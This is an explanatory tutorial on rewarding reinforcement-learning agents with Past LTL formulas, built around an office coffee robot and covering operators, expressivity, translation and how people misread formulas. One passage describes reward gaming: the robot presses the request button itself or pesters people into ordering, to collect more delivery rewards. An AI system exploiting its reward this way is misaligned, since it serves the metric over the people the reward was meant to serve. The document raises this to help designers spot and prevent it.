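# Rewarding agents for patterns in past events: Past LTL and whether neural networks can track them

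## Why some rewards must look at the past

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from the rewards it receives. Usually, the reward at each moment depends only on the situation at that moment. Many ordinary instructions do not fit this setting because they concern the order of events, such as bringing coffee only after someone has asked for it or entering the laboratory only after getting permission. Past-time linear temporal logic (Past LTL) is a formal language for stating such conditions. Each formula is true or false of everything that has happened so far, so a designer can choose a formula and reward the agent whenever it holds.

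### Decision processes and reinforcement learning

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state s and chooses an action a. It then receives the reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because the reward and the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … to the agent. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now; with γ = 0.5, it is worth about 0.1%. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a small discount factor makes the agent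 concentrate on immediate rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) notes that when these processes run without end, some optimal policy depends on the current state alone. A planner for a process with a thousand states therefore has to choose only a thousand actions, one for each state.

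In reinforcement learning, the agent faces such a process without knowing P or R. It tries actions, observes the rewards and new states, and adjusts its policy. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, estimates the total discounted reward to expect from taking each action in each state, and updates that estimate each time the agent takes the action there. If two visits differ in a way the state doesn't record, both update the same estimate, which averages over the difference.

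### The first delivery after each request

Suppose an office robot earns a reward of 1 for the first delivery of coffee after each request, and 0 at all other times. Two requests with no delivery between them count as one open order. The robot's state consists of its position, what it is carrying, and whether a request or a delivery is happening at the current step. Three short histories show why this state isn't enough to determine the reward.

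| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Correct pay at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | nothing | deliver | 1 |
| request | deliver | deliver | 0 |
| nothing | nothing | deliver | 0 |

All three robots can end in the same state, at the desk and handing over a cup. A reward that depends only on the current state and action must then be the same for each. A reward of 1 is too high for the second and third robots, 0 is too low for the first, and anything in between is wrong for all three.

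*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) uses almost the same example to describe what happens to a learner that ignores the past. Depending on how often people ask for coffee and how large the penalty is for making it, the agent may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, whatever the user requests. For simplicity, suppose the robot works in rounds and an unserved request lapses when its round ends. Early in each round, someone asks for coffee with probability p. Later, the robot must decide whether to make and deliver a cup, which earns a reward of 1 if someone asked and incurs a penalty of c either way. By then, nothing in its current state shows whether anyone asked. Always delivering nets p − c per round on average, and never delivering nets 0. A robot that remembers the request delivers only when someone asked, and nets p(1 − c) on average.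 With p = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the robot without memory does best by never delivering and earns 0, while the robot with memory averages 0.2 per round. If p rises to 0.6, the robot without memory does best by always delivering and averages 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the robot with memory.

The problem comes from the choice of state. If the state also records whether an order is open, the reward depends only on the current state again. Gaon and Brafman observe that such a fix is possible in all but pathological cases. The hard part is knowing what to add. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, imagine a care robot that must ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours and must visit all the rooms of a ward in a given order. Its state would have to include the time since the last dose and the next room to visit. Each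 added entry also multiplies the number of states. A yes-or-no entry doubles it, and an hour counter with eight values multiplies it by eight.

Sometimes the designer has little control over what the state contains. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes a navigation task modelled on the game Minecraft, in which the agent receives an image that shows the item it is standing on now but not the items it visited earlier. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) points to a more general result that, under certain representations of the state, some behaviours cannot be encoded by any reward on the current state.

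### Events, histories and policies with a past

A few definitions make the problem precise. An event is a proposition that is true or false at each step, such as "request" or "deliver". An event detector is the function that reads the environment and returns the set of events that hold; most papers call it a labelling function. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give it three inputs: the state before the action, the action, and the state after. A history is the finite sequence of these sets from the first step to the present one, which many papers call a trace. If L₀, L₁, …, Lₜ are the sets so far, a history-dependent reward is a function R(L₀, L₁, …, Lₜ) of the whole sequence, where an ordinary reward would take only the current state and action. The usual name for it in the literature is "non-Markovian reward". In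 the coffee example the history

{request}, {}, {deliver}, {deliver}, {request}, {request}, {deliver}

earns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

Parac and colleagues illustrate the definitions with OfficeWorld, a standard test environment on a 12-by-9 grid. In its Coffee task, the agent must go to the coffee machine and then to the office, and it earns 1 for completing the trip. An agent that starts at square (4, 6), steps left to the machine, steps back and walks two squares down to the office at (4, 4) has the history {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} and earns the reward. An agent that walks straight down from (4, 6) ends at the same square but earns nothing.

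This arrangement depends heavily on the detector, which must capture enough information about events to determine the reward. If it reports a delivery but not who received it, no rule can reward serving the person who asked. The detector must also be accurate. Most methods that learn such reward rules from experience assume a perfect detector, as Parac and colleagues point out, but real sensors make mistakes. If the detector misses a request, a delivery that should be rewarded looks like one nobody requested. Parac and colleagues' method instead assigns a probability to each event.

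In this model, only the reward depends on the past. The transition probabilities remain Markovian, since the coffee machine works the same way whether or not anyone has asked for coffee. But the agent may now need a different kind of policy. The robot could be beside the machine in exactly the same state on two occasions, with an order open on only one of them. If making coffee carries any penalty, the robot should brew a cup when there is an order and wait when there isn't. A policy that maps states to actions can't do both. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore define a policy for these problems as a function from histories to actions, with the same discounted sum as its value.

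But a reward that depends on the past does not always require a policy that does. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two states, in which a proposition p is false in one and true in the other, and the agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. From the first state, one action leads to p with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. The agent needs no memory, because it can take the second action every time, and its choices no longer matter once it has collected the reward. Memory helps when taking an action after the wrong history reduces the agent's total reward. If cups were free, the coffee robot would lose nothing by delivering at every opportunity, so it would not need memory.

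The designer also cannot list the correct reward for every history. With two events, each step has four possible sets of events, so there are 4ⁿ histories of length n. At twenty steps, that is about a trillion histories, and there is no maximum length if the agent keeps working. Brafman and colleagues conclude that the designer needs an implicit specification, a finite description that covers infinitely many cases.

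In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) assigned reward values to formulas of a temporal logic about the past. They also gave an algorithm that converts the resulting problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard techniques can solve. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), they adapted the idea to problems with too many states to list one by one.

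### Writing the condition and keeping the memory

Later work addresses two questions. The first is whether a designer can write the intended condition exactly. English descriptions can be ambiguous. For example, "the first delivery after each request" doesn't specify whether a cup handed over at the moment of a request serves that request, or whether a second request made before the delivery should earn a second reward. A formula built from operators such as "previously" and "since" gives a definite result in each case, but it may not be the one the designer intended.

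The other question is whether a neural network can keep the memory that the condition needs. A designer who has the formula can build that memory by hand, as a small monitor that runs beside the agent. But the agent's policy is often itself a neural network, and it would be convenient if that network could do the remembering. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) shows how to turn this into a mathematical problem. It considers an agent that moves around a grid and earns a reward on reaching a goal square, where the only inputs are reports of whether the agent moved left, right, up or down, or stayed. The histories that earn the reward form a set of strings, which computer scientists call a formal language. A network can then keep track of the reward exactly when it can recognise that language, and there is a large body of theory about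 formal languages to draw on.

"Can" has three meanings here, and a result about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

A network can represent a pattern if some setting of its weights gives the right answer on every history. Theorists call this expressivity. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) studies it without claiming that training would ever reach such a setting. Earlier work proved both that recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, can compute anything a computer can, and that they can only simulate finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. Nowak and colleagues explain that both results are correct because they assume different kinds of arithmetic inside the network.

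Learning means that training finds such weights from a limited number of examples. For the coffee robot, the examples are periods in the office with occasional rewards, and nothing in them marks the request as the thing to remember. Generalising, or length generalisation, means that the trained network stays correct on histories longer than any in its training. For example, a robot trained on episodes of fifty steps may later have to handle a request that has been open for five hundred.

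Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, show that trained transformers can fail at tasks that transformers can in principle represent. They compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models, on a set of tasks. One task, two-hop induction, chains two look-ups, each of which finds an item in the sequence by its content. An idealised transformer can represent this task, but the small transformers they trained failed it even when the test inputs were as long as the training inputs. Another task was checking whether brackets match when the depth of nesting has a fixed limit, a pattern that Past LTL can express. Every theory that applied to this task predicted success, and the networks learned it at the lengths they had trained on. But when trained on inputs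 of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, the networks failed, even though the researchers tried three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position.

Across the suite, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. Altabaa and colleagues attribute this to the way theorists usually prove a task easy, which is to construct suitable weights by hand without any guarantee that training will find them. A theory can also predict failure correctly for the wrong reason. On parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, several theories explain failure by a limit on what transformers can represent. But the trained networks could not fit even their training data, which suggests that the difficulty lies in training instead.

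Length generalisation is the least understood of the three. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares two simple languages. One contains the strings made by joining copies of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" in any order, and the other uses "ab" and "aabb". The languages differ only in the order of letters inside one block, but transformers generalise differently on them. The existing theory of what transformers can represent does not explain why.

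## Writing the reward as a Past LTL formula

To reward the first delivery after each request, a designer has to state exactly which histories earn the reward. Past LTL formulas specify these histories using the connectives of propositional logic (not, and, or) and four operators that refer to earlier steps. Later events cannot change a formula's value at a given step.

### The four operators

The simplest formula is a single event, such as `request`. Larger formulas combine smaller ones by the rules below, where φ and ψ stand for any two formulas and the history starts at step 1.

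| Formula | True at step n when |
|---|---|
| an event | the event detector reports it at step n |
| not φ | φ is false at step n |
| φ and ψ | both are true at step n |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at step n |
| Y φ ("yesterday") | n > 1 and φ is true at step n − 1 |
| P φ ("past") | φ is true at some step from 1 to n |
| H φ ("historically") | φ is true at every step from 1 to n |
| φ S ψ ("since") | ψ is true at some step m ≤ n, and φ is true at every step after m up to n |

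The formula `not deliver S request` (where "not" applies only to `deliver`) is true when an order is open, meaning that someone has made a request and no delivery has occurred at any later step. A request at the present step makes the formula true because there are no later steps to check.

Thiébaux and colleagues start with only Y and S and define P and H as shorthand. P φ means `true S φ`, and H φ means `not P not φ`.

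The first step has no predecessor, so Y φ is false there for any φ. At step 1, `Y not deliver` is therefore false, while `not Y deliver` is true. The two formulas agree at every later step, so mistaking one for the other is easy to miss. The formula `not Y true` holds only at step 1, so it can be used to identify the start of a history.

Notation varies between papers. *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]* uses O, for "once", instead of P, and older papers use diamonds, boxes and circles. More seriously, some authors exclude the present step from P, so their `P φ` means what `Y P φ` means here. The convention can shift even within one paper. Bacchus and colleagues include the present step in "at some point in the past", but their abbreviation for "within the last k steps" starts from the previous step.

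### A reward as a list of pairs

A formula says when to pay, and the designer must also say how much. The usual format is a list of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ), where each φ is a formula and each r is a number. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the amounts whose formulas are true:

R(L₁, …, Lₙ) = sum of rᵢ over all i such that φᵢ is true at step n.

Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate how rewards add up with two conditions. The agent receives 5.2 the first time p holds, and 7.3 at every step from the first occurrence of q onwards. In Past LTL, the pairs are (`p and not Y P p`, 5.2) and (`P q`, 7.3). If p first holds after q has occurred, the agent receives 12.5 at that step.

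Because the amounts add up, a designer can write each part of a task separately. If two people order coffee, the designer writes one pair for each person, with separate request and delivery events, and the robot earns 2 at a step where it serves both. Penalties are written as negative amounts. For example, the pair (`deliver`, −0.5) penalizes the robot for every cup it delivers, whether or not anyone asked for it.

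Because the amounts are added, different lists can also describe the same reward. The pairs (`p`, 3) and (`q`, 2) give the same reward as (`p and q`, 5), (`p and not q`, 3) and (`not p and q`, 2). To avoid adding amounts, a designer can use a decision tree whose tests can be Past LTL formulas, a format that Bacchus and colleagues proposed in 1997. Each history leads to a single leaf, which holds the whole reward.

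### Eight steps of coffee

Three candidate formulas for the office robot each give a reward of 1 when true. The robot's history is request, nothing, deliver, deliver, request, nothing, nothing, deliver.

| Step | Event | Order open? `not deliver S request` | `deliver and Y(not deliver S request)` | `deliver and P request` | `P deliver` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
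| 2 | nothing | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | deliver | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | deliver | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | request | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | nothing | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | nothing | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | deliver | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A reader can fill in the "order open" column from top to bottom without rereading the whole history. An order is open now if there is a request now, or if an order was open at the previous step and there is no delivery now. In general, φ S ψ is equivalent to `ψ or (φ and Y(φ S ψ))`.

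Only `deliver and Y(not deliver S request)` gives the reward as intended, at steps 3 and 8. The Y is needed because the delivery at step 3 has already closed the order, so the formula must check whether an order was open one step earlier. Without the Y, the formula reduces to `deliver and request`, because when a delivery happens, `not deliver S request` holds only if a request happens at the same step. That never occurs in this history, so the agent would get no reward.

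The other two formulas reward different behaviour. Under `deliver and P request`, the robot gets a reward for every delivery after the first request, so it does best by delivering cups forever. Under `P deliver`, it does best by delivering one cup as early as possible, without waiting for a request, and then doing nothing.

Suppose fetching and handing over a cup takes four steps, people ask for coffee every twenty steps, using a cup carries no penalty, and γ = 0.9. The robot's total discounted reward, counted from the first rewarded delivery, is then about 1.1 under the correct formula, 2.9 under `deliver and P request`, and 10 under `P deliver`.

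Even under the correct formula, the robot can earn more if it can cause requests itself. Suppose `request` means that someone has pressed a button, and the robot can press it on its way to the coffee machine. It can then earn a reward on every trip, which raises its total from 1.1 to 2.9, the same total as under `deliver and P request`. Pressing the button several times before one delivery earns nothing extra, because repeated requests count as one open order.

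The problem here is the choice of event. If the detector can tell who pressed the button, the designer can count only presses by people, or add the pair (`robot_press`, −1). The penalty comes before the delivery reward, so with discounting, each trip that the robot triggers itself has a negative total reward. But if the robot gets more orders by pestering people until they ask, the detector registers ordinary requests and neither remedy works.

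### Common patterns

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove listed useful reward patterns in 1996, and later papers have reused and extended their list. The table illustrates the main patterns with coffee examples and shows the steps in the eight-step history at which each would produce a reward.

| What earns the reward | Formula | Steps paid |
|---|---|---|
| Every delivery | `deliver` | 3, 4, 8 |
| Every step from the first delivery on | `P deliver` | 3 to 8 |
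| The first delivery only | `deliver and not Y P deliver` | 3 |
| A delivery at most once every three steps | `deliver and not Y deliver and not YY deliver` | 3, 8 |
| Every delivery once there has been a request | `deliver and P request` | 3, 4, 8 |
| The first delivery after each request | `deliver and Y(not deliver S request)` | 3, 8 |
| A delivery one step after a request | `deliver and Y request` | none |
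| A delivery one or two steps after a request | `deliver and (Y request or YY request)` | 3 |
| Request, delivery and delivery on three consecutive steps | `deliver and Y deliver and YY request` | none |
| Request, delivery and delivery in that order, with any gaps | `deliver and Y P(deliver and Y P request)` | 4, 8 |

The phrase "at most once every k steps" can be formalized in more than one way. The formula in the table rewards a delivery if there was none in the previous k − 1 steps. The formula from Thiébaux and colleagues covers the previous k steps and requires "not deliver" to have been true at each of them. Since Y is false at the first step, their formula, read literally, gives no reward for a delivery in the first k steps of a history.

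Brafman and colleagues express the same idea as a regular expression that the whole history has to match. In their version, a single delivery that comes too soon rules out any later match, so the robot never earns this reward again. If the robot delivers at every step, all of these formulas reward it at most once, because each unrewarded delivery also blocks the reward for the next. A designer might not want this, but rewarding every third delivery in an unbroken run would require counting in cycles, which no Past LTL formula can do.

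A deadline can be measured from the most recent request or from the oldest open one. The formula `deliver and (Y request or YY request)` uses the most recent request. If people ask at steps 1 and 4 and the robot delivers at step 5, it earns the reward even though the first person waited four steps. To measure from the oldest open request, the designer can start from `deliver and Y(not deliver S request)` and add a condition that withholds the reward if an order was open at each of the previous three steps. The delivery at step 5 then earns nothing, because an order was open at steps 2, 3 and 4.

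A penalty for lateness can apply as soon as the deadline passes. The formula `YY request and not deliver and not Y deliver` is true exactly two steps after a request if the robot has not delivered since. In the eight-step history, this happens at step 7.

The first-delivery formula is also useful for tasks other than coffee delivery. Suppose a robot needs fresh permission each time it enters a restricted area. Brafman and colleagues use this rule as an example of a condition that is awkward to write with future operators alone. If permission and entry never happen on the same step, an entry is legitimate when the Past LTL formula `enter and Y(not enter S permission)` is true. The designer can penalise every other entry with the pair (`enter and not Y(not enter S permission)`, −10).

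Under `deliver and Y(not deliver S request)`, a cup that arrives at the very moment of a request does not serve it. On the history {request, deliver}, {deliver}, the formula pays 0 and then 1. If the simultaneous cup should count, the designer can write

`deliver and (request or Y(not deliver S (request and not deliver)))`,

which pays 1 and then 0.

### Looking forwards instead

Most work on temporal logic uses operators that refer to future steps. Standard linear temporal logic (LTL) evaluates a formula from the first step of an infinite sequence, using the operators X ("at the next step"), F ("now or at some later step"), G ("now and at every later step") and U ("until"). A variant called LTL on finite traces applies the same operators to finite sequences.

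The obvious future formula for the coffee robot is `G(request → F deliver)`, where the arrow means "if … then". It is true if a delivery eventually follows every request. On an infinite sequence, no finite history can refute it, because the missing delivery might still come. Brafman and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the history so far as complete and checking the formula again at each step.

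In the eight-step history, the formula is true at steps 3, 4 and 8. It would also be true at every step before the first request. The agent is therefore rewarded whenever no order is open, and a robot that nobody ever asks for coffee would earn the reward at every step. This is easier to see in the equivalent past formula, `not (not deliver S (request and not deliver))`. Alternatively, the designer can give the reward only when the episode ends, but then the agent gets no feedback until that point.

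Thiébaux and colleagues designed $FLTL, a future language with an extra symbol, `$`, which means "the agent receives the reward now". In it, the first-delivery rule is

`G(request → X(not deliver U (deliver and $)))`.

The formula requires the first delivery after a request to earn the reward. Its "until" is weak, so a delivery need never come. The formula allows extra rewards, so the semantics adds the principle that a history is rewarded only if the formula cannot hold otherwise. The planner applies this principle one step at a time. At step 3 it first assumes that the delivery is unrewarded, finds that this would violate the requirement from step 1, and therefore gives the reward. At step 4 no requirement is outstanding, so it gives no reward.

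Looking ahead allows some strange formulas. `X p → $` requires a reward now if p is going to happen next. The planner withholds the reward, and if p then occurs, it reports an error with the sequence that caused it instead of going back to add the reward. `G(p → $) or G(not p → $)` requires a reward either for every p or for every absence of p, without specifying which. Thiébaux and colleagues exclude both kinds of formula. Past LTL needs no such restriction, because every formula has a definite value as soon as the step occurs.

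Opinions differ on whether past or future formulas are easier to read. Brafman and colleagues note that people who verify software and hardware mostly use future logics and consider them more natural. In an earlier draft, *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi described $FLTL as "a little less intuitive" than past logic, with a more complicated semantics. Which is easier probably depends on the pattern. "Every request gets a response" refers to events after the request. But a reward usually concerns what has just happened, as in "this delivery answers an open request", which refers to an earlier event.

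Length depends on the pattern too. Brafman and colleagues describe a physician who must check a patient and then update the record, over and over, uploading the records now and then and always at the end. In LTL on finite traces their formula has five clauses. If exactly one of the three events occurs at each step, a past formula needs only one line:

`upload and H(record if and only if Y check)`.

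The formula is true when the latest event is an upload, and updates have occurred directly after checks and at no other time. The same condition is even shorter in the language Brafman and colleagues prefer, which adds regular expressions to future logic.

Past LTL and LTL on finite traces can express the same conditions, but the formulas can differ greatly in length. Artale and colleagues report that for some families of conditions the shortest past formula is exponentially longer than the shortest future formula, and for other families the reverse is true.

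### Translating future formulas into past ones

A designer who has a future formula can try to translate it into Past LTL. In 2006, Thiébaux and colleagues knew of no simple general method for translating between their language and Past LTL, although every pattern in their list had a natural form in both. Artale and colleagues (2026) give a method for formulas whose only temporal operators are X and F. It produces a formula of the form F α, where α refers only to the past and can serve as the reward formula.

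The method first rewrites formulas that refer to different steps so that they describe everything from the latest step. For example, "a request at the next step and a delivery three steps from now", written `X request and XXX deliver`, becomes `XXX(YY request and deliver)`.

Next, the method moves every "or" outwards. For example, a formula might require some step at which two implications both hold: if p₁ then eventually q₁, and if p₂ then eventually q₂. Each implication holds either because its condition is false or because the later event occurs, which gives four alternatives. The exponential growth arises because each further implication doubles the number of alternatives, so ten implications give 1,024.

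Each alternative now contains one or more chains of events, and the method rewrites each chain from the last event backward. For example, `F(request and F(deliver and F thanks))` describes a request, then a delivery, then thanks. At the moment of thanks, the same chain is `thanks and P(deliver and P request)`.

A matching lower bound shows that no method for these formulas can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Artale and colleagues generated 20 random formulas for each target size from 5 to 50 and found that the output grew exponentially in most cases, though the nesting depth of temporal operators grew only linearly.

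Formulas with "until" are even harder to convert into past formulas. The best known general method can produce a past formula whose length is triply exponential in the length of the original, and Artale and colleagues know of no implementation. They suspect that even the best possible method would have to list nearly every order in which a set of events could occur, and ten events can occur in more than 3.6 million orders.

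But most reward patterns are small. When a future formula on finite traces nests at most two temporal operators, its past translation has polynomial length. Artale and colleagues point out that this case includes the standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for business processes, and the trajectory constraints in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. For a condition the size of the coffee rule, the designer's main concern is whether the formula expresses the intended condition.

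### How people misread formulas

Researchers often describe temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, but none had tested it on people other than their own authors.

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of how people understand LTL. It began after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience corrected it. The researchers then ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered questions, which helped the researchers find the most revealing ones. In later rounds, they put selected questions to 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a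 panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

| Share of answers that were wrong | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula from English | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People found formulas much harder to write than to read, and a reward designer has to write them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always", so that a rule meant for every step applied to only one. Many people also misread "x until y" as true when y never happens. Half of the 57 students made this mistake when translating formulas into English, as did nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud.

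Some differences came instead from the English wording. Several students took "Blue will turn on" to mean a change from off to on, but the researchers meant only that the light would be on at some point. The same distinction matters when a handover of coffee lasts several steps. `deliver` is true throughout the handover, so a pair that rewards `deliver` gives its reward at each of those steps. A pair that rewards `deliver and not Y deliver` gives its reward only at the start.

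Greenman and colleagues tested only future operators, so the percentages may not apply to Past LTL, but similar misreadings are possible there. For example, `not deliver S request` is false in an office where nobody has asked for or delivered anything, because S requires a request to have occurred. A reader who takes "until" too weakly may also take S too weakly and think the formula is true.

Siu and colleagues studied a harder task that is closer to judging a reward. They showed 62 people a small grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical thresholds. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win the game, whether some plan could satisfy it and still lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases and received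 a bonus for each correct answer.

The average score was 45%, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers. Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the whole problem. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

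People also erred mainly in one direction, usually judging valid specifications correctly but usually misjudging those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan, and their reanalysis of Greenman and colleagues' data showed signs of a similar bias. A reward designer could make the same mistake by checking only that a formula rewards a good history. The formula may also reward bad histories, and an agent in training will look for any history that is rewarded.

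### Checking a formula

Both studies suggest using concrete examples alongside specifications. In one of Greenman and colleagues' questions, the formula required that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the one after. Describing this as a light that blinks for ever is wrong, because the formula is also true if the light never comes on. Eight answers across the rounds involved an error of this kind. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might have avoided the error if they had also had to write one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example executions beside a specification.

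Before looking at any formula, the designer can write down several short histories and the reward the agent should get at the last step of each. Five such histories are enough to reveal the most likely mistakes in the coffee rule.

| History | Intended payment at the last step | A wrong formula that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| {deliver} | 0 | `P deliver` |
| {request}, {deliver} | 1 | `deliver and (not deliver S request)` |
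| {request}, {}, {deliver} | 1 | `deliver and Y request` |
| {request}, {deliver}, {deliver} | 0 | `deliver and P request` |
| {request}, {deliver}, {request}, {deliver} | 1 | `deliver and P request and not Y P deliver` |

Short histories can reveal errors that a longer, more natural one hides. Brafman and colleagues give a regular expression for rewarding only the first achievement of a goal after a command. It requires a command, then at least one step without the goal, and then the goal. On the eight-step coffee history, it gives a reward at steps 3 and 8, as intended. But it gives none for {request}, {deliver}, because the delivery comes immediately after the request.

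A short program can do this check more thoroughly. With two events, there are only 84 histories of one to three steps, so the program can evaluate two candidate formulas on all of them and print every history where the results differ. The shortest history that separates the correct formula from `deliver and P request` is the single step {request, deliver} if the events can coincide, and {request}, {deliver}, {deliver} if they cannot. The designer then only has to say which reward is right, which is easier than judging a formula in the abstract.

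Tools for temporal logic can also compare two formulas on histories of every length and either find a disagreement or show that there is none. Artale and colleagues used such a tool to debug their translator by checking that its output was equivalent to its input. A designer can do the same with past and future versions of one rule, or with two formulas that different people wrote from the same English sentence. A language model that translates the sentence into a formula has to resolve the same ambiguities, so its output needs the same tests.

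Comparing two formulas won't reveal a misunderstanding they share. To counter the bias that Siu and colleagues found, the designer can look for the history that earns a large reward with the least effort and ask whether it is acceptable. For the coffee robot, this is the history in which the robot presses the request button itself.

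## Which patterns Past LTL can and cannot express

A one-line Past LTL formula can specify a reward for the first delivery after each request, but no formula can specify a reward for every second delivery. Both rules need only two states of memory, so the difference isn't due to the amount of memory. Formal language theory explains why only the first rule can be expressed and provides a test that a designer can apply by hand.

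### From formulas to automata

If the only events are `request` and `deliver`, each step of a history is one of four sets of events. We can treat each set as a letter, so a history is a string over a four-letter alphabet. In *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) define the language of a formula as the set of histories at whose last step the formula is true. For example, the language of `P request` is the set of all histories with at least one request.

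A finite automaton has a finite number of states, a start state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and letter. Some of its states are accepting. The automaton accepts a history if it ends in an accepting state after processing the letters in order. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the histories in it. The table describes two automata for the coffee robot.

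| Rule | State | After an empty step | After a request | After a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery after each request | closed | closed | open | closed |
| | open | open | open | closed |
| Every second delivery | even | even | even | odd |
| | odd | odd | odd | even |

The first automaton tracks `not deliver S request`, with "open" as its accepting state. A step with both a request and a delivery leads to "open". The designer gives a reward of 1 for each delivery that occurs in the state "open" or, for the other rule, in the state "odd".

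Regular expressions describe the same languages. They combine letters by union, concatenation, and the star, which means "any number of repetitions". A star-free expression may not use the star but may use the complement, which means "every string except these". Star-free expressions can still describe infinite languages, because the complement of the empty set is the set of all strings. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that the language a\*b\* is star-free even though it is written with two stars, because it contains exactly the strings in which no b comes directly before an a.

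### The star-free languages

The star-free languages can be described in several other ways. They are the languages definable in first-order logic over positions, whose formulas refer to steps with phrases such as "some step x" and "every step y", compare their order, and state which events hold at them. They are also the languages recognized by automata that never count in cycles. An automaton counts in cycles if repeating some block of letters takes it around a loop of two or more different states.

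| Description | "An order is open" |
|---|---|
| Past LTL | `not deliver S request` |
| First-order logic | Some step x has a request, and no step after x has a delivery |
| Star-free expression | Any string, then a request, then a string without deliveries |
| Automaton | "closed" and "open", as above |

Schützenberger characterised the star-free languages algebraically in 1965. McNaughton and Papert's 1971 book *Counter-Free Automata* connected them with first-order logic and with automata that don't count. Kamp had shown in 1968 that temporal logic with both "since" and "until" can express the same patterns as first-order logic. For histories with a last step, the past operators alone are enough.

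The open-order automaton can move back and forth between its states only by reading different letters. Any block that contains a request or a delivery leads to the same state from either starting state. In the automaton for every second delivery, repeating the single letter "deliver" is enough to go round the loop.

No Past LTL formula can produce such a loop. At each step, φ S ψ becomes true if ψ is true, becomes false if φ and ψ are both false, and otherwise keeps its previous value. No step can reverse the value, turning true into false and false into true. When a block of steps repeats, each repetition has the same effect on a "since" that contains only events. It either sets the value, clears it or keeps it. Doing any of these twice is the same as doing it once, so the value settles. The operators one level further out then have settled inputs, and they settle one repetition later. Y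 only delays a value by a step, so it also adds at most one repetition. If the operators in a formula nest k deep, every value has settled by repetition k + 1.

Gretton formally proves in *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning* that Past LTL cannot express rewards that depend on counting in cycles. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck stated this result in 1985 but did not prove it.

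### The repetition test

A regular language is star-free exactly when there is a number n such that, for all strings x, y and z,

x yⁿ z is in the language if and only if x yⁿ⁺¹ z is.

Here yⁿ means the block y repeated n times, x and z are whatever comes before and after it, and the same n must work for every x, y and z. To show that a pattern is not star-free, it is enough to find one block y for which, for every n, going from n to n + 1 repetitions can change whether the string matches the pattern.

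**Strict alternation of pick-up and drop-off.** Suppose each step is either a pick-up or a drop-off, and a history is correct if it starts with a pick-up, ends with a drop-off and alternates in between. This looks like counting in twos, but it passes the test with n = 2. If the block has even length and alternates, a third copy changes nothing. Any other block already breaks the alternation when it occurs twice. Bergsträßer and colleagues give a past formula for this language, which in the notation used so far is

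`dropoff and H(dropoff → Y pickup) and H((pickup and Y true) → Y dropoff)`.

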